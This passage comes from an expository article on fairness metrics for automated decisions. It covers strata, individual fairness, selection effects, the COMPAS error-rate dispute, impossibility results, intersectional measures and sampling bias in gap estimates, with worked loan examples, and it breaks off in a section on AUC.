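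The dispute is about which facts may serve as strata. Žliobaitė gives the example of education, which might explain part of a gap in hiring between natives and immigrants. Using education as a stratum seems reasonable if the job requires it, and much less so if the employer asks for a degree the work doesn't need. Neighbourhood is a harder case. American banks used to refuse loans in neighbourhoods where many residents were not White, a practice called redlining. A bank that does this treats everyone in a neighbourhood alike, so an auditor who accepts neighbourhood as a stratum will find no unexplained gap.

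Mancuhan and Clifton's 2014 measure is much stricter. Under it, a fact that correlates with group membership cannot justify any difference between groups. The measure detects redlining, but Žliobaitė objects that it can also indicate discrimination at a university because one programme is harder to enter than another. If more women apply to the harder programme, the whole resulting gap counts as discrimination.

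A bank may also have influenced the facts it wants to use as strata. Fawkes and colleagues point out that interest rates affect whether borrowers repay, so a bank that charges one group higher rates will see more defaults in that group. If it then stratified by past defaults, it could explain away a gap it had helped create.

Researchers have tried to form strata automatically. Calders and colleagues predicted each person's group from the other recorded facts, sorted people into five bands by that prediction, and compared decisions within each band. But somebody still has to choose which facts to use in the prediction, and Žliobaitė notes that the results can change with the settings. An auditor who reports a conditional gap therefore needs to justify the choice of strata as well as the calculation.

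### Similar people, similar decisions

A bank can satisfy statistical parity and still treat people arbitrarily. It could close the loan gap by approving 110 of the 530 people the model refused in group B, chosen by lot. Only about 17 of the 110 would repay, and the other 420 people, many with the same qualifications, would still be refused.

In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a condition on pairs of people instead: those who are similar for the purpose of the decision should get similar decisions. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the usual formula. If p is a person's chance of approval and d(i, j) is the distance between persons i and j, the condition is

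|p(i) − p(j)| ≤ L × d(i, j)

for every pair, where L is a fixed number. If L is 1 and two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances may differ by at most 0.1. A strict threshold generally breaks this rule, because two almost identical people on either side of it have chances of 0 and 1. Dwork and colleagues therefore allowed decisions to be partly random. An auditor can also apply the condition to the score R, which usually changes more gradually.

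Individual fairness of this kind often conflicts with statistical parity. If group B has lower scores on average, equal approval rates require separate thresholds, so some people with the same score get different decisions. Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite a proof that, under common conditions, both can hold only in trivial cases.

The formula needs a distance for every pair of people. A practical substitute is the consistency score, which Zemel and colleagues introduced in 2013. For each person the auditor finds the k most similar people in the data, whatever their group, and counts how many of them got a different decision. In Žliobaitė's version, for N people,

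consistency = 1 − (1/(kN)) × Σ |Ŷ(i) − Ŷ(j)|,

where the sum runs over every person i and each of that person's k nearest neighbours j. A score of 1 means that everyone got the same decision as all their neighbours.

Suppose the bank refused an applicant with an income of $30,000 and five years of credit history. The data contain six other people, and k is 3. One auditor measures distance only as the difference in income, in thousands of dollars. Another adds 5 to that distance for each year of difference in credit history.

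| Other applicant | Income ($1,000s) | Years of history | Decision | Distance by income | Distance by income and history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 | Refuse | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 31 | 2 | Refuse | 1 | 16 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 | Refuse | 1 | 21 |
| 4 | 36 | 5 | Approve | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 38 | 5 | Approve | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 35 | 6 | Refuse | 5 | 10 |

The nearest neighbours by income alone are applicants 1, 2 and 3. The bank refused all of them, so this person's consistency is 1. The nearest neighbours by income and history are applicants 4, 5 and 6. Two of them got loans, so the consistency is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Missing records can also change the result. If the bank had lost the files of applicants 4 and 5, the second auditor would use applicants 6, 2 and 1, who were all refused, and would also calculate a consistency of 1.

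The choice of distance is the weak point of both methods. Dwork and colleagues suggested that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. In practice, the person who calculates a consistency score usually chooses it, often by giving equal weight to whatever facts are in the dataset. This choice settles most of what people dispute about fairness. Two students with the same exam mark are similar if only marks are compared, but perhaps not if one of them had a private tutor. Benítez-Peña and colleagues report that individual measures are rarer than group measures in applied work because similarity is hard to specify. They also warn that a distance based on facts shaped by past inequality can perpetuate that inequality.

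Žliobaitė uses redlining to show how badly consistency can fail as a measure of fairness. Suppose all White applicants live in one neighbourhood and all other applicants in another, and the bank, looking only at where people live, approves everyone in the first and refuses everyone in the second. Each person gets the same decision as their neighbours, so consistency is a perfect 1 (unless k is very large), but the statistical parity difference is −1, the worst possible value.

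Situation testing, an older method that Luong, Ruggieri and Turini proposed in 2011, would detect this. For each person in the protected group, they compared the decisions for the most similar people inside the group with those for the most similar people outside it. The comparison always includes members of both groups, but when the groups have little in common, even the most similar people outside the protected group may not be very similar to that person.

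### Who counts as an applicant

The statistical parity difference and the disparate impact ratio use only each applicant's group and the decision, so they avoid the problem of selective labels. They still require a list of applicants, and people decide whether to apply partly by guessing their chances of a favourable decision.

In the first version of group B, the bank treats both groups identically at each loan size. Suppose half of the 460 people who wanted large loans hear that the bank is unfriendly and do not apply. If they are typical of the 460, the bank approves 46 of the remaining 230 large loans and 424 of 770 loans in all. Group B's approval rate rises from 0.470 to 0.551 and the gap shrinks from −0.11 to −0.03, although the bank has not changed any decision. Comparing the groups within strata solves the problem in this case, since the approval rate for large loans is still 20%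 in both groups.

Comparing applicants for loans of similar size doesn't correct for selection bias if the people who don't apply are the ones the model would have refused. In that case, the bank approves 470 of 770 applicants from group B, a rate of 0.610, which is 0.03 higher than the rate for group A. Among applicants for large loans, it approves 40% of group B and 20% of group A. An auditor using either measure would conclude that the bank favours group B.

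In 2021, Dai and colleagues modelled applicants who choose firms strategically according to their chances of success. According to Fawkes and colleagues' summary of the result, a firm with a history of discriminatory hiring can drive away one group and then look fair relative to the people who still apply. For example, a town might have 1,000 men and 1,000 women who are qualified for a firm's jobs. All the men apply, but only 50 of the women do, because they know the firm's reputation. The firm hires 200 men and 10 women, which is 20% of each group of applicants, so the difference between the hiring rates is 0 and their ratio is 1. Among everyone qualified, it hires 20% of the men and 1% of the women, a ratio of 0.05.

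The wider comparison is also difficult, because some of the 950 other women may prefer different work. Fawkes and colleagues see no universal answer, so they ask auditors to state which population they have chosen, how it differs from the people in the data, and why it suits the task.

The 1978 guidelines already dealt with part of this. Regulators could find adverse impact at a ratio above 0.8 if the employer's actions had discouraged one group from applying. If an employer had kept no applicant records, regulators could compare its workforce with the local labour market and infer adverse impact from a shortfall.

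The guidelines also covered the reverse case, in which an employer looks worse because it recruits more widely. Suppose a firm hires 20% of its male applicants and 20 of the 100 women who apply. After a recruitment campaign, 400 women apply and the firm hires 50 of them, while the men's rate stays at 20%. The firm has hired more women, but their hiring rate has dropped to 12.5%, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's has fallen from 1 to 0.63. Regulators could disregard a low ratio when special recruiting had made the pool of applicants unusual.

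## Equal error rates, equal predictive value and the COMPAS dispute, 2016 and 2017

Statistical parity does not account for what happens after a decision. In 2016 a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, led computer scientists to return to measures that compare decisions with outcomes, as psychologists had done in the 1970s. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which sold the score, replied that it was fair, using the same records as ProPublica.

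### Two verdicts from the same records

COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10. *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that it uses more than 100 facts, such as age and criminal history, but not race. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new arrests within two years. They counted any score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as a prediction of re-arrest. Y=1 means a new arrest and Ŷ=1 means that COMPAS flagged the person as higher risk, so a positive is bad for the defendant.

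| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, flagged (true positives) | 505 | 1,369 |
| New arrest, not flagged (false negatives) | 461 | 532 |
| No new arrest, flagged (false positives) | 349 | 805 |
| No new arrest, not flagged (true negatives) | 1,139 | 990 |
| Base rate | 0.394 | 0.514 |
| False positive rate | 0.235 | 0.448 |
| False negative rate | 0.477 | 0.280 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.591 | 0.630 |

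ProPublica compared people with the same outcome. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants. Among those whom police arrested again, it had failed to flag 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants.

Northpointe compared people with the same prediction. A judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will be arrested again, so a flag should indicate the same chance of a new arrest for everyone. COMPAS did well by that standard. Of the defendants it flagged, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants had a new arrest. This difference of 0.04 is just under two standard errors from zero, while the gap of 0.21 in false positive rates is about 13 standard errors from zero. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed both sides' findings on ProPublica's data. The gaps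 in error rates also persisted at other cut-offs.

Northpointe objected that ProPublica had set the cut-off too low and ignored the difference in base rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers the first point well. Even when only scores of 8 or more counted as a flag, Black defendants with no new arrest were three times as likely as White ones to be flagged.

The answer on base rates is weaker. ProPublica divided the true positive rate by the false positive rate, which gives 2.23 for White defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, and inferred that a White defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But this ratio measures how much a higher score raises the odds of a new arrest, and those odds were already higher for Black defendants. In ProPublica's own table, 59% of White defendants with higher scores were arrested again,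 compared with 63% of Black defendants with higher scores.

Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) overstate the case in *A Review of Fairness* when they write that several papers refuted ProPublica's claim of bias. Much of the criticism concerned the choice of measure, as Chouldechova notes, and did not show that the error rates were wrong. However, Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the two-year samples.

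### Measures that use the outcome

A few months after ProPublica's report, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gave the error-rate measures their current names. Equal opportunity, which is Cole's rule from 1973, requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group. Equalized odds also requires this equality among people who would default, so both the true positive rate and the false positive rate must match across groups. The loan model satisfies both conditions, with a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.25 in each group. A model that predicts perfectly always satisfies both conditions, but it can violate statistical parity.

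Since equalized odds involves two gaps, auditors need a way to combine them. There are two common summaries:

equalized odds difference = the larger of |true positive rate gap| and |false positive rate gap|,

average odds difference = ½ × (true positive rate gap + false positive rate gap).

Both summaries are 0 for the loan model. For COMPAS, with Black defendants as group B, the gaps are +0.197 and +0.214, so the first summary is 0.214 and the second is 0.206.

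The average can hide a serious problem because gaps with opposite signs cancel. Suppose a worse model approves 280 of the 400 repayers and 210 of the 600 defaulters in group B, while its decisions in group A stay the same. Its true positive rate in group B is 0.70 and its false positive rate is 0.35. The model makes both kinds of mistake more often in group B than in group A, yet the average odds difference is still 0, while the larger gap is 0.10.

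A positive prediction is bad for a defendant, so Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe equal opportunity as equal false positive rates, which they also call "predictive equality".

Northpointe's measure was predictive parity, which requires equal positive predictive values across groups. The loan model fails it because 83% of its approvals in group A are right but only 68% in group B. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, list two further conditions. Accuracy equality requires the same share of correct decisions in each group, and treatment equality requires the same ratio of false negatives to false positives.

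| Condition | What must be equal | Loans, group A | Loans, group B | COMPAS, White | COMPAS, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | True and false positive rates | 0.80 and 0.25 | 0.80 and 0.25 | 0.52 and 0.23 | 0.72 and 0.45 |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy equality | Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Treatment equality | False negatives / false positives | 1.20 | 0.53 | 1.32 | 0.66 |

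Accuracy differs little between the groups in either case, because it counts harsh and lenient mistakes equally. The last row gives the ratio of lenient mistakes to harsh ones. COMPAS wrongly passed over 132 White defendants for every 100 it wrongly flagged, compared with 66 Black defendants for every 100. However, the ratio also depends on how many people in each group have each outcome. The loan model has identical error rates in both groups but still fails treatment equality, because group A has more repayers to refuse by mistake and fewer defaulters to approve by mistake.

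Calibration within groups applies to the score instead of the decision. Of the people in a group who get a score of 0.7, 70% should turn out to be positives:

P(Y=1 | R=r, A=a) = r for every score r and group a.

Chouldechova uses a weaker version, in which people with the same score must have the same chance of the outcome in both groups, but the score need not equal that chance. This version suits COMPAS, whose scores are not probabilities. The loan model would fail both versions if the bank gave the same score to everyone it approves, because approved applicants in group A are more likely to repay than those in group B.

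COMPAS is poorly calibrated by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel report in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, so a judge who applied the same cut-off to both would detain women who posed less risk than some of the men released.

### Why no cut-off could have satisfied both sides

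Chouldechova showed that the two sides' demands conflict whenever base rates differ. Let p be a group's base rate, n its size and PPV its positive predictive value. By definition,

true positives = n × p × true positive rate,

false positives = n × (1 − p) × false positive rate.

Dividing the wrong positive decisions by the right ones gives

false positives / true positives = (1 − PPV) / PPV.

Substituting the first two lines into the third and rearranging gives the identity

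false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × true positive rate.

In group B of the loan example, p is 0.40 and PPV is 320/470. The right-hand side is (0.40/0.60) × (150/320) × 0.80 = 0.25, which matches the group's false positive rate.

The model can influence every quantity in the identity except the base rate, p. If PPV and the true positive rate are the same in two groups with different base rates, the false positive rates must differ. To raise PPV in group B to group A's 0.828 while still approving 80% of repayers, the bank would have to cut group B's false positive rate to (0.40/0.60) × (100/480) × 0.80, or 0.11, by approving only 67 defaulters instead of 150. The model would then satisfy predictive parity but not equalized odds.

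Berk and colleagues give an example with invented parole data. Half of the women fail on parole, and the model is wrong about 40% of those who fail and 40% of those who succeed. Its predictions of failure and of success are also wrong 40% of the time. For the men, they double the number who fail, and the model is still wrong about 40% of those who fail and 40% of those who succeed. But now 25% of its predictions of failure and 57% of its predictions of success are wrong.

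The identity only partly supports Chouldechova's claim that the COMPAS error gaps are a direct consequence of predictive parity and unequal base rates. The odds of a new arrest were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for White defendants. With equal PPV and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would therefore have been 1.63 times the rate for White defendants. It was actually 1.91 times as high, mostly because COMPAS correctly flagged a larger share of the Black defendants whom police arrested again. Equal PPV and unequal base rates made some gap unavoidable, but they did not determine its size or which error rate it affected. A different score could have had equal PPV and equal false positive rates, but it would have missed more of the Black defendants whom police arrested again.

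### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that does not depend on a cut-off. They considered calibration within groups together with two "balance" conditions, which require both groups to have the same average score among people who would repay and the same average score among people who would default. They proved that all three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

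The proof is short. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of repayers. Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to its number of repayers, so the average score in the group equals the base rate:

(1 − p)x + py = p.

For the loan applicants this gives one equation per group:

- Group A: 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6
- Group B: 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4

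The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every defaulter has a score of 0 and every repayer a score of 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many other solutions. A score could then meet all three conditions without perfect prediction, though not every score would. For example, a bank could give everyone the base rate as their score, but this would be useless for choosing among applicants.

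The result holds for any method of producing scores, including human judgement, and even when the model knows each person's group. A model can still meet one side's criterion. For example, the loan model has equal error rates, and COMPAS is roughly calibrated by race.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved a version of their result for approximate equality. If the three conditions hold to within a small proportion ε, the data must be within some distance f(ε) of perfect prediction or of equal base rates, and f(ε) shrinks to 0 as ε does. So when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, a model can't come arbitrarily close to satisfying all three conditions, though it may satisfy them within a looser tolerance.

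Suppose a model approves 510 of the 600 repayers and 120 of the 400 defaulters in group A, and 300 of the 400 repayers and 120 of the 600 defaulters in group B. The gaps are −0.10 in the true positive rate (0.85 in A and 0.75 in B), −0.10 in the false positive rate (0.30 and 0.20) and −0.095 in PPV (0.81 and 0.71). An auditor who accepts gaps of up to 0.10 would pass the model on all three measures, even though the base rates differ by 20 points and the predictions are far from perfect, but would have to fail it if the limit were 0.02. Whether the conflict matters in practice depends on the tolerance, the difference in base rates and the quality of the predictions.

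### One threshold and two distributions of risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel dispute the assumption behind both impossibility results that equal error rates are worth having. They argue that a decision maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone. They say error rates will then usually differ between groups for reasons other than discrimination.

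The threshold depends on the gains and losses from each decision. If a bank gains g from a repaid loan and loses l from a default, it should expect to profit from lending to applicants whose score is above l/(g + l). If g and l are equal, the threshold is 0.5. In court, the threshold is the cost of detaining someone divided by the benefit of preventing a crime.

Suppose the bank replaces its model with one whose scores are perfectly calibrated, and approves every applicant who scores 0.5 or higher. The 2,000 applicants are the same as before.

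| Score R | Group A, applicants | Group A, would repay | Group B, applicants | Group B, would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 400 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 300 | 120 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 200 | 120 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 320 | 100 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 400 |

Two people with the same score have the same chance of repaying and get the same decision, whichever group they belong to. But the true positive rate is 500/600, or 0.83, in group A and 200/400, or 0.50, in group B. The false positive rate is 0.50 in group A and 0.17 in group B. Half of group B's repayers have scores of 0.2 or 0.4, compared with a sixth of group A's, so the same threshold excludes more of them. Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity either. PPV is 0.71 in group A and 0.67 in group B, because more of the approved applicants in group A have the top score.

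Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. An error rate averages over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it, whereas a double standard means treating people near the threshold differently. Borsboom and colleagues made a similar argument about psychological tests in 2008.

Hardt and colleagues propose equalising the error rates without changing the scores. The bank sets a separate threshold for each group and, where needed, uses a lottery to decide which applicants with a given score to approve. Here it could approve only applicants with scores of 0.8 in group A. In group B it could approve those with scores of 0.6 and 0.8, plus one in nine of those with 0.4, chosen by lottery. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 0.53 and a false positive rate of 0.20.

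But the bank now refuses 300 people in group A with a 60% chance of repaying and approves about 33 in group B with a 40% chance. Its surplus of repaid loans over defaults also falls, from 400 under the single threshold (700 repaid, 300 defaulted) to about 333 under equalized odds. No rule based on these scores can satisfy equalized odds and produce a larger surplus.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that if every detention counts as an equal harm and every prevented crime as an equal benefit, the best unconstrained rule uses one risk threshold for all defendants. Under the same assumptions, the best rule with equal false positive rates generally needs a different threshold for each group. In the Broward County data, they found that equalizing false positive rates substantially reduced public safety.

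A gap in false positive rates can also close without anyone being treated better. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) mentions that police could lower a group's rate by arresting more innocent people whom the score rates as low risk. About 1,640 such arrests of Black people would have brought the Black false positive rate in ProPublica's table down to the White rate of 23%, but the same 805 people would still have been wrongly flagged.

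### The case for comparing error rates

Defenders of error rates start from the people who bear the mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that defendants who would not reoffend have done nothing to deserve higher scores than similar people in another group. Chouldechova calculates what this means for punishment. If a flag adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average difference between groups, among people who do not reoffend, is that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. Were a COMPAS flag to add a year in jail, Black defendants with no new arrest would on average spend 78 days longer there than their White counterparts. This holds even if every judge follows the same rule. (Where a high score brings extra help instead of a penalty, the gap works in the other direction.)

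Hardt and colleagues also make an argument about incentives. When a model poorly predicts which members of a group would repay, a single threshold places the burden of its errors on those who would. Under equalized odds, the bank shares that burden, so it has a reason to collect better information about the group's members.

Suppose the bank in the loan example stops using individual records for group B and gives all 1,000 applicants there a score of 0.4. The scores are still calibrated, since 40% of the group would repay, and the bank still applies the same threshold to everyone. Yet it now refuses the whole group, including the 100 people who previously had scores of 0.8. An auditor who checked only calibration would find nothing wrong, although the true positive rate in group B has dropped from 0.50 to 0.

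Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that calibration is a weak safeguard for this reason, and they compare the tactic to redlining. They propose requiring the most accurate scores available and then applying one threshold. That resolves the problem in the example, but an outside auditor who sees only scores and outcomes cannot tell whether the bank ignored useful information or the applicants in group B were harder to tell apart. A gap in error rates is a reason to find out which, for instance by checking whether more facts about group B would improve the predictions.

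The case for a single threshold also depends on assumptions about harms and outcomes. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detaining Black defendants might do more social harm, which could justify different thresholds. They also warn that arrests are a poor record of crime, because police arrest Black and White people at different rates for the same minor offences, so they suggest predicting arrests for violence, where they expect less distortion. If some of the 12-point difference in COMPAS base rates comes from policing, then equally risky people do not have equal scores, and a single threshold does not treat them alike. The recorded base rate also depends on who is in the data, and selection that changes it must also change at least one of the other three rates in Chouldechova's identity.

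## Measures for many groups, scores, rankings and causal claims, from 2017

The measures in the COMPAS dispute compare two groups on a yes-or-no decision. Many banks and courts deal with more than two groups, and many models produce a score, a ranked list or an amount. From 2017, researchers proposed measures for these cases. They also tried to measure whether a person's group caused the decision.

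### Combinations of groups

A model can treat men and women alike, and racial groups alike, but still treat one combination of race and sex badly. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give the example of a model that approves only Black men and White women. If all four combinations are equally common, the model approves half of each sex and half of each race, but it refuses every Black woman and White man.

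Something similar could happen in the loan example. Suppose each group of 1,000 applicants has 500 men and 500 women.

| | Men approved | Women approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 390 of 500 (78%) | 190 of 500 (38%) | 580 of 1,000 (58%) |
| Group B | 135 of 500 (27%) | 335 of 500 (67%) | 470 of 1,000 (47%) |
| Both groups | 525 of 1,000 (52.5%) | 525 of 1,000 (52.5%) | 1,050 of 2,000 (52.5%) |

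An audit by sex finds no gap, and an audit by group finds the usual gap of −0.11. But among men, the gap between group B and group A is −0.51.

Kearns and colleagues therefore compare every subgroup with the whole population. For a subgroup g, they require

|P(Ŷ=1 | g) − P(Ŷ=1)| × P(g) ≤ γ,

where P(g) is the subgroup's share of the population and γ is the largest violation the auditor will accept. For men in group B, the left-hand side is |0.27 − 0.525| × 0.25, or 0.064. It can never exceed 0.25, because it equals P(g) × (1 − P(g)) times the gap between the subgroup and everyone else. Kearns and colleagues tested a version for false positive rates on crime data from American communities, with subgroups defined by 18 protected characteristics.

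The auditor has to specify which subgroups to check, because an imperfect model can't be fair to every conceivable subgroup. The people it misclassifies are themselves a subgroup. Even a limited class, such as all combinations of recorded characteristics, can contain a huge number of subgroups. Kearns and colleagues prove that checking them all is computationally hard in the worst case, although standard learning algorithms can often do it in practice.

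The factor P(g) gives less weight to subgroups too small to measure reliably. In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018), Foulds, Islam and colleagues object that this hides harm to minorities. In their example, a model gives a favourable outcome to 80% of the majority and 10% of the minority. If the minority is half the population, the violation is 0.175. If it is 1%, the violation is only 0.007, although the model treats its members just as badly.

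Their alternative, differential fairness, gives every subgroup the same weight. For each decision y and each pair of subgroups g and h, it requires

e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ=y | g) / P(Ŷ=y | h) ≤ e^ε.

The measure is the smallest ε that satisfies this, and 0 means equal rates. A ratio of four-fifths corresponds to an ε of 0.22. In the table above, the approval rates of men in the two groups give ln(0.78/0.27), or 1.06, and their refusal rates give ln(0.73/0.22), or 1.20, so ε is 1.20. A limit on ε also holds for broader groups, such as all women, because their approval rate is an average over subgroups and cannot fall outside the range of the subgroups' rates.

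*Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) extends the definition to true and false positive rates. Small subgroups are difficult to assess because they provide little data, as *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) points out. If a model refuses all five members of a subgroup, the estimated ε is infinite. *Intersectionality and Testimonial Injustice in Medical Records* (2023) sets ε at 0.01, so if the rate in one subgroup is 50%, the rate in another can be at most 50.5%. Even with 10,000 records in each subgroup, the standard error of the gap would be 0.7 percentage points, more than the permitted difference.

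*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a compromise by Molina and Loiseau. They limit the expected number of people who face discrimination greater than ε, so a very small subgroup cannot determine the result alone.

### Why the largest gap is too large

Two simpler summaries work for any rate and any number of groups. The largest gap, which Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit calculates, is the highest group rate minus the lowest. Worst-group performance is the lowest group rate, such as a face recognition system's accuracy in the group where it is least accurate.

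In small samples the largest gap is biased upwards, which means that on average it exceeds the true gap. Suppose a bank has ten groups and tests its model on 50 repayers from each. The model approves 80% of repayers in every group, so the true gap is 0. The number approved in each group varies by chance around 40, with a standard deviation of 2.8. If F(k) is the chance that a group has at most k approvals, the expected difference between the highest and lowest of the ten counts is

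Σ [1 − F(k)¹⁰ − (1 − F(k))¹⁰],

summed over k from 0 to 49. This comes to 8.6 people, a gap of 0.17. In 93% of such test sets the gap would be above 0.10, which many auditors would report as unfair. Random error does not cancel out here because the calculation picks the luckiest and unluckiest groups.

| Groups | Repayers in each | Expected largest gap when the true gap is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 0.03 |
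| 10 | 50 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.06 |

The first three rows use the same 500 people. An auditor who divides them into 20 groups by age and two by sex would probably conclude that the model is less fair by age, even if it is equally fair by both.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) found that all six summary measures it examined were too high on average in simulations, and that the error grew with the number of groups. The simulations divided 5,000 people into between 5 and 150 groups, and each set-up was repeated 1,000 times.

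They recommend the variance of the groups' rates instead, because its bias has a simple formula. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the mean of the groups' squared standard errors, so the auditor can subtract that mean. In the example of ten groups, each squared standard error is 0.0032 and the expected observed variance is also 0.0032, so the expected variance after subtraction is 0.

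A confidence interval for this variance needs a further correction. Auditors often use the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test set and recalculates the measure for each. Every new sample adds sampling error to the error already in the data, so the auditor has to subtract about twice as much. In simulations with 100 groups of 50, all served equally well, the 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance after a single correction, but contained it 99.7% of the time after the double correction. Ferrara and colleagues warn that bootstrap intervals are still unreliable when groups are extremely small.

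The correction can change the conclusion of an audit. Lum and colleagues trained a model on Adult, a set of 1994 American census records, to predict who earned more than $50,000. The uncorrected intervals indicated that true positive rates differed by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero. The correction removes only sampling error, so a false gap caused by lost files would remain.

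The largest gap also leaves out every group between the extremes. True positive rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 have a largest gap of 0.2, and so do rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (Sheng, Zhang and Diao, 2025) proposes measures that use every group, including the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0.04 for the first set of rates and 0.06 for the second. But the Gini index has the same weakness as the disparate impact ratio, because it changes if the auditor counts the repayers the model refuses instead of those it approves. For the first set, it rises from 0.04 to 0.16.

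### Proposals from 2026

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that sampling error cannot explain. For each subgroup, the auditor calculates a confidence interval for the gap between its members and everyone else. The "significant excess" is the distance from 0 to the nearer end of the interval, or 0 if the interval contains 0. The auditor then averages the excess over all subgroups. Suppose a model approves 70% of 50 repayers in one subgroup and 80% of 450 others. The interval runs from −0.23 to 0.03, so the excess is 0. With a hundred times as many people, the interval runs from −0.113 to −0.087, and the excess is 0.087. A result of 0 can therefore mean either equal treatment or too little data, and data are most often scarce for small minorities.

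Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, use sample size in a different way. They take the error rates of two groups, e₁ and e₂, as known and ask how large a sample a statistical test would need to detect the difference:

N = ½ × [(z_α + z_β) / (arcsin√e₁ − arcsin√e₂)]².

The constants z_α and z_β depend on the test's significance level and power. A smaller N means more bias, and N is infinite when the error rates are equal. The researchers applied the formula to published results for five face recognition systems. The table shows three of these systems, tested on Asian women and men.

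| System | True positive rate, women | True positive rate, men | Difference (points) | Ratio of error rates | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 79.8% | 14.8 | 1.73 | 154 |
| 2 | 81.6% | 94.4% | 12.9 | 3.32 | 101 |
| 5 | 90.0% | 96.8% | 6.8 | 3.11 | 214 |

System 1 is the most biased of the five by difference, the least biased by ratio and the second least biased by N. Changing the significance level or power multiplies every N by the same constant, so the ranking stays the same. But the value of N has no meaning without those choices, and Ivrissimtzis and colleagues use it only to rank systems. They leave open what would happen with a different statistical test.

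Other recent work deals with decisions that have more than two outcomes. Suppose the bank offers loans at a standard or a high interest rate. In group A it refuses 42% of applicants, offers 10% the high rate and offers 48% the standard rate. In group B the figures are 53%, 30% and 17%. The gap in approvals is still −0.11, but the gap in standard-rate loans is −0.31. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, would report 0.31, the largest difference for any outcome k and any two groups a and b:

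max |P(Ŷ=k | A=a) − P(Ŷ=k | A=b)|.

They define similar measures for equalized odds, predictive parity and accuracy, and compare them with the common shortcut of treating one outcome as positive and merging the rest. On Adult, which they recoded into three classes by income and education, their measure gave a gap of 0.32 between the sexes. The shortcut gave 0.05 with low income and low education as the positive class. Some of this difference follows from the definitions, because the maximum over three classes cannot be smaller than the gap for one of them. But the shortcut can also exaggerate unfairness. In data on university students, grouped by gender and by whether they came from abroad, the largest accuracy gap was 0.24 for a model with three outcomes and 0.40 for one trained only to identify students who were still enrolled.

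Having more than two outcomes also weakens one of the conflicts between measures. When base rates differ, a yes-or-no model can satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds only if its decisions are unrelated to the outcome. Grazioso and colleagues prove that a model can satisfy both with three or more outcomes, under strict conditions. For example, the groups might differ only in how many people default and how many pay late, while the model refuses the same share of defaulters as of late payers. They consider this very unlikely in practice.

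### Scores, rankings and amounts

An auditor can use a measure for scores without choosing a threshold. The usual one is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

An auditor can calculate the AUC within each group or take the repayer from one group and the defaulter from the other. Kallus and Zhou proposed the cross-group version in 2019 and applied it to COMPAS. The bank's calibrated scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 show why both are useful:

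- Repayer and defaulter both from group A: 0.725
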